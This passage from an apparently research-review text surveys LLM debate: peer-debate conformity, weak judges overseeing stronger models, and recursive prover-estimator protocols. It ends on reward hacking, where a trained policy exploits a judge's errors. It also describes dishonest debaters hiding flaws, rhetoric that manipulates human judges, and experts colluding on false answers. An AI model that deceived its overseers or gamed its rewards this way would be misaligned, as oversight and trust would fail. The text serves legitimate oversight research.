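All three procedures more than doubled Qwen's score on the mathematics problems, so comparing debate only with a single answer would have wrongly credited the arguments with a gain that came from revising and voting. Debate scored lowest of the three in five of the six rows. The unrelated arguments were coherent solutions to other problems and may have helped as worked examples, but relevant arguments should have helped more.

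Bertalanič and Fortuna partly blame conformity and report that copies adopted the most common answer among their peers up to 85.5% of the time. That figure is misleading because it appears to include copies that already held the most common answer and kept it. In a small test with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, the rate was 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of copies changed their answers.

In two cases, copies of a model agreed more after debate than after self-reflection but were no more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, 90.1% of Qwen's copies gave the team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-reflection. For Llama on the mathematics problems, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. When Qwen's copies read two peers instead of nine, their agreement on the multiple-choice questions fell to 81.6% and accuracy stayed at 60.7%.

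Conformity alone should make debate useless rather than harmful, because if every copy adopted the majority's answer, the final vote would repeat the early one. Something close to this happened with Qwen2.5-32B on the mathematics problems, where agreement reached 96.5% and no team changed its answer in the last round.

Debate lowers accuracy only if copies also abandon right answers that would have won the vote, either because a majority held them or because the wrong answers were split. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that this happens. The study formed ten different teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and took a vote before and after two rounds of debate. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three sets, five times.

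Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On CommonsenseQA it fell for all ten teams, by an average of 3.4 points. The average loss on MMLU was the same, while accuracy on GSM8K rose by an average of 0.3 points. Many individual changes are small compared with the margin of error, but a fall for all ten teams on CommonsenseQA is hard to attribute to chance, even though the teams share models.

The weaker models caused most of the harm. A team of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU after debate, not far above guessing. The accuracy of three copies of GPT-4o-mini never changed by more than 0.8 points, but a team of two copies and one Mistral lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 2.2 on CommonsenseQA. Debate therefore seems riskier for teams that mix strong and weak models than for copies of a strong one.

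Wynn and colleagues also found that an agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. They interpret this as social influence, which is plausible. But an agent is also more likely to be alone in its answer on questions it finds hard, and its answers to those questions are less stable regardless of what other agents say.

They then tried to counter conformity by telling the agents that they would receive a payoff of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and that they should maximise the total. Agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The payoff had no consequences for the agents, so this tests only the effect of the prompt's wording, not the effect of a real incentive.

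### Starting from more varied answers

If copies tend to converge, it helps to include the right answer from the start. Zhu and colleagues sample ten answers instead of five and start the debate from the five with the most distinct answers, which requires no training. If eight of the ten answers are A, one is B and one is C, the debate begins with all three options, whereas five random samples would often contain only A.

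This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Qwen's gain looks surprisingly large because its average number of distinct answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. If both averages cover the same questions, nearly three-quarters of the additional answers were right.

Debates that began with varied answers beat a vote among five answers in 11 of 16 comparisons, for example by 83.6% to 80.8% on CommonsenseQA with Qwen. On the full range of MMLU subjects, the broadest test, they lost by about two points with both models. The method also samples ten answers before the debate begins, so it should be compared with a vote among ten. Choosing answers for variety also discards information about how common each one was. If eight of the ten sampled answers were A, a debate that begins with A, B and C doesn't reflect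 that.

This study gives little evidence that variety by itself makes debate more useful. Across 26,624 debates that began from ordinary samples, the correlation between the variety of the starting answers and the gain from debate was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. Both correlations are statistically significant but account for less than 1% of the variation. Bertalanič and Fortuna increased variety by raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7. On the mathematics problems, this cut Qwen's initial agreement from 58.4% to 49.5%, but two rounds of debate raised agreement to 82.5%, almost the same as after debate at the lower temperature, and accuracy hardly changed.

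### Losing right answers along the way

In these experiments, debate did the most harm to Ministral on the mathematics problems. In the last round, copies that had the right answer gave it up 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' arguments, while copies that had a wrong answer corrected it 10.7% of the time. The team's accuracy fell from 27.7% at the start to 20.7%. The copies agreed with each other less after debate than after self-reflection, so they were not following the majority.

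Ministral also did worse with unrelated arguments than with none, so a long prompt full of other text alone seems to have disrupted its reasoning. There were 100 attempts in which self-reflection led to the right answer and debate didn't. In 56 of those, a majority of the debating copies had been right before they read any arguments.

A similar collapse on the multiple-choice questions was mostly an artefact of the token limit. With a limit of 350 tokens per response, 82.2% of Ministral's final answers in debate were unreadable, and debate trailed self-reflection by 26.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points.

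Bertalanič and Fortuna identify a third failure, in which at least one copy in a team has the right answer but the vote selects a wrong one. They measure it by the share of questions on which at least one copy is right, minus the share on which the vote is right. For Ministral on the mathematics problems, this gap was 53.0 − 20.7 = 32.3 points. On the multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 13.7 points for Qwen to 24.3 for Llama.

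This gap is hard to attribute to debate, because on the multiple-choice questions it was larger after self-reflection, at 21.0 points for Qwen and 41.7 for Llama. Some gap is also inevitable with four options, because ten copies guessing at random would include at least one right answer 94% of the time, and a vote could not reliably identify it.

The share of multiple-choice questions on which at least one copy was right is more informative. For Qwen, it started at 75.3%, rose to 87.7% after self-reflection, and was 74.3% after debate. Some of the new right answers were surely lucky guesses, but the result counts against debate as a cure for degeneration of thought, because copies that reviewed their own work found more new right answers than copies that read each other's. These were peer debates, in which no copy was assigned to disagree.

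The reasoning model Qwen3-8B showed less of this damage. In the first round of debate on 100 multiple-choice questions, copies of the model corrected 3.3% of all answers and changed 0.6% from right to wrong, and the accuracy of their vote rose from 86% to 90%. On the mathematics problems, it fell from 73% to 72%. The test is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that models that reason at length before answering may be harder to mislead.

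### Rewards for winning and rewards for agreeing

Chen and colleagues, who tested different debate formats on GPT-4's mistakes (see the section on opposing roles), trace the failures to what each format encourages debaters to do. They treat debate as a game with two debaters and a judge. The judge knows the debaters' first answers and reasoning, X₀, then reads their messages, M, and chooses between two possible answers. R(X₀) is the lowest error rate the judge could achieve from X₀ alone.

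In competitive debate, each debater wants the judge to choose its assigned answer, whether or not it is right. If the judge ignores the messages, a debater gains nothing by making them informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the judge loses nothing by ignoring them. Nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, a situation economists call a *babbling equilibrium*. The judge's error rate remains R(X₀), as if there had been no debate.

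That is the worst case for an ideal judge, who can always disregard the transcript. Real judges can do worse, because confident rhetoric may sway them. (Training debaters to win adds the risk of judge hacking, in which they learn to exploit the judge's errors.)

Chen and colleagues classify Du and colleagues' method as consensus-seeking debate, in which debaters work toward agreement by dropping the points they dispute, so only the agreed part of M remains. Discarding evidence can't improve the best possible decision, and it makes that decision worse whenever the dropped points would have changed the verdict. Chen and colleagues instead propose collaborative debate, which rewards each debater for how much its message reduces uncertainty about the right answer and lets the judge see everything.

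From this they derive a ranking in which collaborative debate has the lowest error rate, then consensus-seeking debate, then competitive debate. But the ranking doesn't compare like with like. With V for the error rate, J for the judge's strategy and e for an equilibrium between the debaters, the definitions are

- V(competitive) = min over J of max over e of the chance of error;
- V(consensus) and V(collaborative) = min over J of min over e of the chance of error.

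Competitive debate is therefore judged by its worst equilibrium, while the other two are judged by their best. Consensus-seeking debate also has bad equilibria, because two debaters can agree on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debate has informative equilibria too. When Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, they are in effect betting that competitive debaters will reach an informative equilibrium.

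The analysis shows that rewarding debaters for winning guarantees nothing by itself. Collaborative debate avoids this problem largely by definition, since it rewards debaters for information about the right answer, but someone has to know that answer to give the reward.

### The collaborative protocol

In the experiments nobody received any reward, and the formats differed in their prompts and procedures. The collaborative one works as follows:

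1. Two different models each judge whether a response contains an error. If they agree, the debate doesn't take place.
2. If they disagree, each debater looks for evidence that the other missed, and concedes points that the other has right.
3. Debaters support their claims with quotations, and a program checks that these match the source exactly.
4. Each debater lists ways in which its own claims could be wrong and states how confident it is.
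5. A judge, running on the same model as one of the debaters, reads the whole transcript and decides.

This also helps prevent the loss of dissent, since neither debater has to give up its position and the judge sees the full disagreement.

Chen and colleagues tested it on three kinds of GPT-4 output (mathematics problems written to a specification, checks of factual claims, and verdicts on whether a question is answerable). Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the average F2 scores were:

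| Format | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Llama 3.1 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Competitive | 62.1 | 71.0 |
| Consensus-seeking | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| Collaborative | 83.5 | 83.1 |

The large difference is between competitive debate and the other methods. Collaboration beats consensus by 1.4 points with one judge and 0.6 with the other, a small but statistically significant difference. Collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Mistral Small scored 79.4, below GPT-4o-mini alone.

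F2 gives more weight to missed errors than to false alarms, so a checker can score well even if it raises too many alarms. In one run on the mathematics problems, the scores for the GPT-4o-mini and Llama pair imply that collaborative debate caught every error but about 36% of its alarms were false. On F1, which weights missed errors and false alarms equally, the pair averaged 76.3 with collaborative debate, 76.1 with consensus-seeking debate and 74.9 with the better model alone.

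Unlike most of the methods in the previous section, the protocol beat a vote that used the same number of tokens, whether the vote's 14 samples came from GPT-4o-mini or Llama. It also beat a vote that drew on both models, even when that vote used 28 calls.

The benefit seems to come from one model being right where the other is wrong. A perfect judge who always sided with the correct model would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and task. Copies of a single model differ in this way much less.

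## Whether debate helps a weaker judge oversee stronger models

In an oversight experiment, a debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right verdict, whether or not the debaters improve their own answers. Both debaters may know the truth from the start, and in many experiments one of them must argue against it. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it has no help or hears only a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. Most experiments offer two possible answers, so a judge that learns nothing useful is right about 50% of the time.

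### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In the first clear success, both the debaters and the judges were people. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters at New York University, to argue about science-fiction stories and to judge each other's debates. Only the debaters had read the story. Each speech could include up to 250 characters of verified quotation, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story.

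The judge could end the debate after any round and received a score of log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who stops at once and gives the right answer 50% scores −1, while one who requests three more rounds and reaches 90% scores about −0.30. Judges therefore score higher by continuing while the debate is still informative.

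Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were only 68% as long. In 46% of the errors after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. After consultancies, 52% of errors came from a consultant obscuring the evidence. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful experts should make debate work better and consultancy work worse, but they found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 took the experts' roles.

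Khan and colleagues did find a difference with model debaters. For each speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions, and ratings from the same model decided which was the most persuasive. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy the other judges lost by not reading it. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judge more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. The judge became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

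These results are good evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the setting favours the honest side. The judge in these experiments lacks only the text, so a verified quotation can settle the question. An opponent may help mainly by finding the passage the other debater left out. A supervisor of a very capable model, however, could have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

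### When the judge can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues tested this harder case on mathematics, coding, logic and image problems, using judges that were weaker models than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when a coin flip decided which answer the consultant argued for. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat the judge's own unaided answer. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model. Debate can beat consultancy without beating the unaided judge because a consultant who is wrong half the time can leave a judge worse off than no consultant.

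Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap by letting the models say what they thought. Their procedure goes:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
2. A second instance of the same model, the critic, decides whether the solution is right, and may agree with it.
3. Both write a speech, and then a second one after reading the first speeches.
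4. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is right.

The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

The researchers scored the judges with *macro-F1*. The F1 score for the verdict "right" combines how often that verdict is justified with the share of right solutions that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the corresponding score for the verdict "wrong". It penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%.

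The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone, the change in macro-F1 from adding a critic, and how often the judge checked claims for itself when it reached a correct verdict:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy (%) | Judge checks, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7, 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
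| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5, 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5, 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7, 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

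In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A proposer's defence had made judges more willing to approve any solution. The critic gave them something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if two conditions hold:

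- *The critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.* The comparison is with a judge that has seen only the solution. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or 0.7 points better (the small Qwen pair).
- *The judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check.* The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once a critic was present, and instead summarised what the two sides had said.

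A large gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge isn't enough to satisfy the first condition. The gap was 8.5 points for the Qwen pair that benefited, while it was 8.7 for the gpt-oss pair. It also isn't enough for models to check solutions better than they produce them, because the debater did so in all five pairs.

Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The figures for checking on the programming tasks come from a sample of about 20 transcripts for each combination of verdict and truth.

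Rebuttals added no benefit, since judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique therefore gave the whole benefit with less computation, much as the first exchange gave nearly all the benefit in Ferreira and colleagues' peer debates. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain debate's advantage, at least on the programming tasks, where adding a second independent consultant reportedly did not close the gap to debate.

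It is less clear what the judge contributed. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so anyone willing to trust the critic could have used its opinion directly. A judge is useful because the critic might be dishonest, but nobody in this experiment told the critic to deceive or rewarded it for winning. The results show that a weak judge can use a second opinion from a strong and apparently sincere model, but the experiment didn't test whether the judge could resist a critic that was trying to mislead it.

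### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model judges on the same kind of question. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Someone who thinks such aircraft have never existed will probably believe the false statement, that the policy dealt only with exploratory research. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief like this.

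Each judge chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

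The gains for people and GPT-5.2 are statistically significant, and so is the loss for Gemma, a small open model. The other changes could be due to chance, though the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 comes close to the usual threshold for significance.

People who talked to a single consultant got no better, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that people improved after reading a debate. The percentages imply about 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are about 1.2 standard errors apart. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and if that was partly bad luck, some of its rise may be a return to its normal level.

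The human judges also remained far less accurate than most of the models. Even Gemma was more accurate before reading a debate than people were after reading one. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had little to learn from a debate and more accuracy to lose. People had more to learn, but an accuracy of 57.6% is too low to be a reliable signal for training or approving a system.

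To give models something to unlearn, the researchers put a true or false general belief into the judge's prompt. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 stick more closely to whichever belief it had received. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so these results may partly measure which instruction a model follows.

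### Several judges instead of one

Pooling several people's verdicts helped more than anything else Carro and colleagues tried. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% afterwards. The researchers computed these votes from judgments they had already collected and did not test them on a new group of people. In a separate condition, judges talked to each other after reading the debate, but this did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it).

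Panels of models gained little from debate, and seven judges did no better than three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion did improve accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that used five different models. But those judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

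### When the adviser is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) aimed to get closer to everyday use than assigned consultancy does. The researchers told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always. The model, a version of GPT-4, had answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it, and the others went straight to the chat.

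Reading both sides gave people no overall advantage, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong, and these cases matter most for oversight. In a second study, participants who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

Accepting every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time gives 75% accuracy without any oversight. An oversight method has to beat that figure to be useful on average, which is a much higher bar than the 50% a judge gets by trusting an assigned consultant. (A method could still be worth using if it caught the worst errors.)

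### Rhetoric that moves human judges

Debate depends on judges who respond to evidence more than to presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with four detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. For each story, one model debater accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. The judges had not read the stories.

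The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments, leaving the other side's speeches and the facts of the story unchanged. The rewritten version used one of four techniques:

- *anchoring*, which presents favourable information early so that it colours what follows;
- *fallacies*, such as a false choice between two explanations;
- *jargon* that sounds professional but adds nothing;
- *verbosity*, meaning longer speeches with an additional supporting reason.

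Each of 369 people judged one debate. To estimate the effect of the techniques, the researchers fitted

logit P(judge chooses side A) = α + βX,

where X is 1 if side A used a technique, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. (The logit turns a probability into log-odds, so that a straight line can describe it.) On average, a technique moved 8.6% of judges towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone, so the study can't rank them.

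Only 30% of people correctly identified the side using a technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who wrote that they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about other things. This suggests that telling judges to look for hard evidence might help, though careful readers may just be more likely to mention it.

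The effect could be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. But a debater trained to win might find techniques that work better than these four. The study also has no consultancy condition, so it shows that judges can be manipulated during debate but not that they would be safer without it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But each mystery was debated in only one order, so the difference could also arise because two of the four mysteries were easier.

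### Cooperation instead of competition

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether weak judges would do better if the experts tried to settle their disagreement. They took 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers and one of them was right. In debate, each expert had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and could adopt each other's answer. The judge was GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

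| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always trust the better expert | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did about as well as choosing at random between the two experts' answers. In eight of twelve conditions it did worse than letting the experts argue separately, and in ten it did worse than disagreement resolution.

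Cooperation's advantage over debate depended on the judge being weak. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from opposing arguments that it would miss when the experts agree.

However, the weak judges did little judging. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result is therefore better evidence of how well two strong models can resolve a disagreement than of whether a weak one can supervise them. GPT-4o was especially changeable, with half of its switches going from the wrong answer to the right one and more than a third going the other way. On average, disagreement resolution also scored lower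 than always trusting the better expert, although it scored higher with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.

Jiang and colleagues assume the experts are honest. Two dishonest models could agree on a false answer, and a judge that relies on their agreement would accept it.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Judges | What the judge lacks | Debaters' sides | Result for debate |
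|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | Assigned | Beats consultancy with human debaters |
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | The story | Assigned | Beats consultancy and judging alone |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | Mostly ability | Mostly assigned | Beats assigned consultancy, mixed against judging alone |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models | Ability | Free | Beats open consultancy in three pairs of five |
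| Carro and colleagues | People and models | Specialist knowledge | Assigned | People gain, models mixed |
| Liu and colleagues | People | The story | Assigned | Open to manipulation |
| Jiang and colleagues | Models | Ability | Own first answer | Worse than two separate consultants |

Hidden information probably explains most of the difference between the early successes and later results. A judge who can't read the story starts near 50% accuracy, and each debater can supply evidence the judge can't get otherwise. Carro and colleagues also use this to explain why their model judges gained less than Khan and colleagues' did.

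The judge's lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in the detective study had not read the story either and were right only about half the time. Michael and colleagues' judges could question the debaters, ask for more rounds and rely on verified quotations, while the detective study had six fixed speeches and a false suspect chosen to look guilty. The judge's ability to verify claims may matter as much as the information the judge lacks.

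That would also explain much of the conflict between the two 2026 studies of models that argue for their own opinions. Elasky and colleagues' judges could run a suspicious input through a program or compare a proposed rule with the coloured grids. A small model that reads two accounts of a graduate-level chemistry problem has few such tests. Jiang and colleagues also used only questions on which the experts had disagreed, so the judge could not learn who was right from the fact that one expert objected. In Elasky and colleagues' study the critic could agree, so the judge could use its agreement or objection as evidence.

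Assigning models a side matters mostly because it makes consultancy easier for debate to beat. It can't explain the gains Elasky and colleagues found, since no model in their study had to defend an answer it rejected.

The difference between human and model judges is the hardest to interpret. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped both, while Carro and colleagues found a clear benefit only for people. But the human and model judges in Carro's study also differed in how much they already knew, so the result may reflect that knowledge rather than people being better at judging debates. A fairer test would use facts that neither group could already know.

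### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

All these debates are short. A debate about a very large problem would have to be *recursive*, meaning that a debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent disputes one of them, and the process repeats until a person can check what remains. This creates the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that contains a flaw neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation.

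In the standard example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from the Miller–Rabin test, a fast calculation, that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't produce a factor, and no known method finds one quickly for numbers of this size. The dishonest debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is false for at least one range but not which, and will probably challenge a range where the claim is true. The dishonest debater can then divide that range into ten more.

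In this example the honest debater could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test. The worrying cases are those where a debater has good reason to think a conclusion is false but has no such short proof. If a debater must find a flaw to win, a dishonest opponent can avoid losing by making the flaw hard to find.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. The *prover*, Alice, makes the argument, and the *estimator*, Bob, only has to say how likely each part of it is:

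1. Alice breaks her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each one.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. Alice breaks that subclaim into further subclaims, and the process repeats.
5. After d levels, a person judges the claim that remains.

If Bob's probability was p, and the claim turns out to have the value z (1 for true, 0 for false), Alice's reward in that round is proportional to

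a(z − p),

where a is 1 if she said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she accepted it. Bob loses what she gains. Until the last round, z comes from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so Alice profits if his estimates contradict each other. The stakes rise from round to round, and human judgment decides the last and largest reward.

In the simplest case, only one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. Alice can't find the false claim any better than he can, so she will probably choose a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to 0.01, and at the level after that to 0.001. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, even though Bob never finds it.

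### What the proof requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. An honest Alice can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how fragile her argument is. Whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as Bob's computing power allows. Alice can therefore get the honest reward only by answering nearly all questions correctly.

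The guarantee for honest arguments requires that Alice know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up and that her argument be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's truth value changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds do. The claim becomes false if a quarter of the supporting studies change sides, because only half of all the studies would then support the drug. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 probability of changing and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100.

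If no stable argument exists, Bob can still defeat false claims, but true ones may lose too. An honest Alice who tried to show that a number is prime by going through ranges would fail because the protocol provides no way to distinguish her argument from the dishonest version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept rejecting true claims as the safer kind of error. No one yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

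Computation is another obstacle, because the amount that their proof allows Bob grows with 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guaranteed reward is also small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1/256, and η has to be smaller still. The first version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected.

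*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or randomly picks a subclaim for the next level, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support a claim, when at most half do. She must then have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. These make up at least a quarter of the papers she listed as supporting, so checking one of those at random catches a lie with probability at least 1/4. If she claims that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single false entry could create the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

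The chance of tracing a false claim through all d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1/64, so 300 independent runs would expose a false claim about 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims if each claim had 99 subclaims.

This protocol also has stronger guarantees. On every individual question, each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. The earlier protocol limits Alice's reward only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy may depend on hers.

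Both proofs treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a source that correctly answers any sufficiently small question, so neither protects against a judge who makes mistakes. If people misjudge certain small claims predictably, as the detective study suggests they might, a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards those claims. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment purely as a source of answers needs at least about ρ^d queries. To use fewer, researchers would have to assume something about how human judgments relate to each other.

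## Training models through debate

When two models are prompted to debate, a judge's mistake affects only that verdict. In training, the verdict becomes a reward that changes the model's weights. If the judge regularly makes the same mistake, the model can learn to cause it.

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained. When another language model acts as the judge and assigns the rewards, the method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). RLAIF lets developers train on tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research, but it risks *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting scoring errors instead of getting better at the task. Debate adds a critic that earns rewards for pointing out flaws the judge would otherwise miss.

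### How a policy finds a judge's weaknesses

Judge models can make crude errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), one judge accepted a single opening curly bracket as the correct answer to 63% of 471 mathematics problems.

Lyu and colleagues use an error's *exposure* to predict which error a policy will exploit first. If the policy produces a trick in a fraction p of its responses, and the judge wrongly accepts it with probability f, then N responses receive on average N × p × f rewards for the trick. Their runs used 256 responses per training step. With invented rates, for example, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and succeeds 60% of the time brings about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and succeeds 90% of the time brings about one, so the policy should learn the first trick sooner. In all 12 of the main runs where a policy exploited its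 judge, it started with the trick that had the highest exposure. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted response gets a push of

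√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

which is 2.47 when the judge accepts one response in eight and 0.54 when it accepts six. On an easy problem, a successful trick is one accepted response among many, but on a hard one it may be the only response that earns anything.

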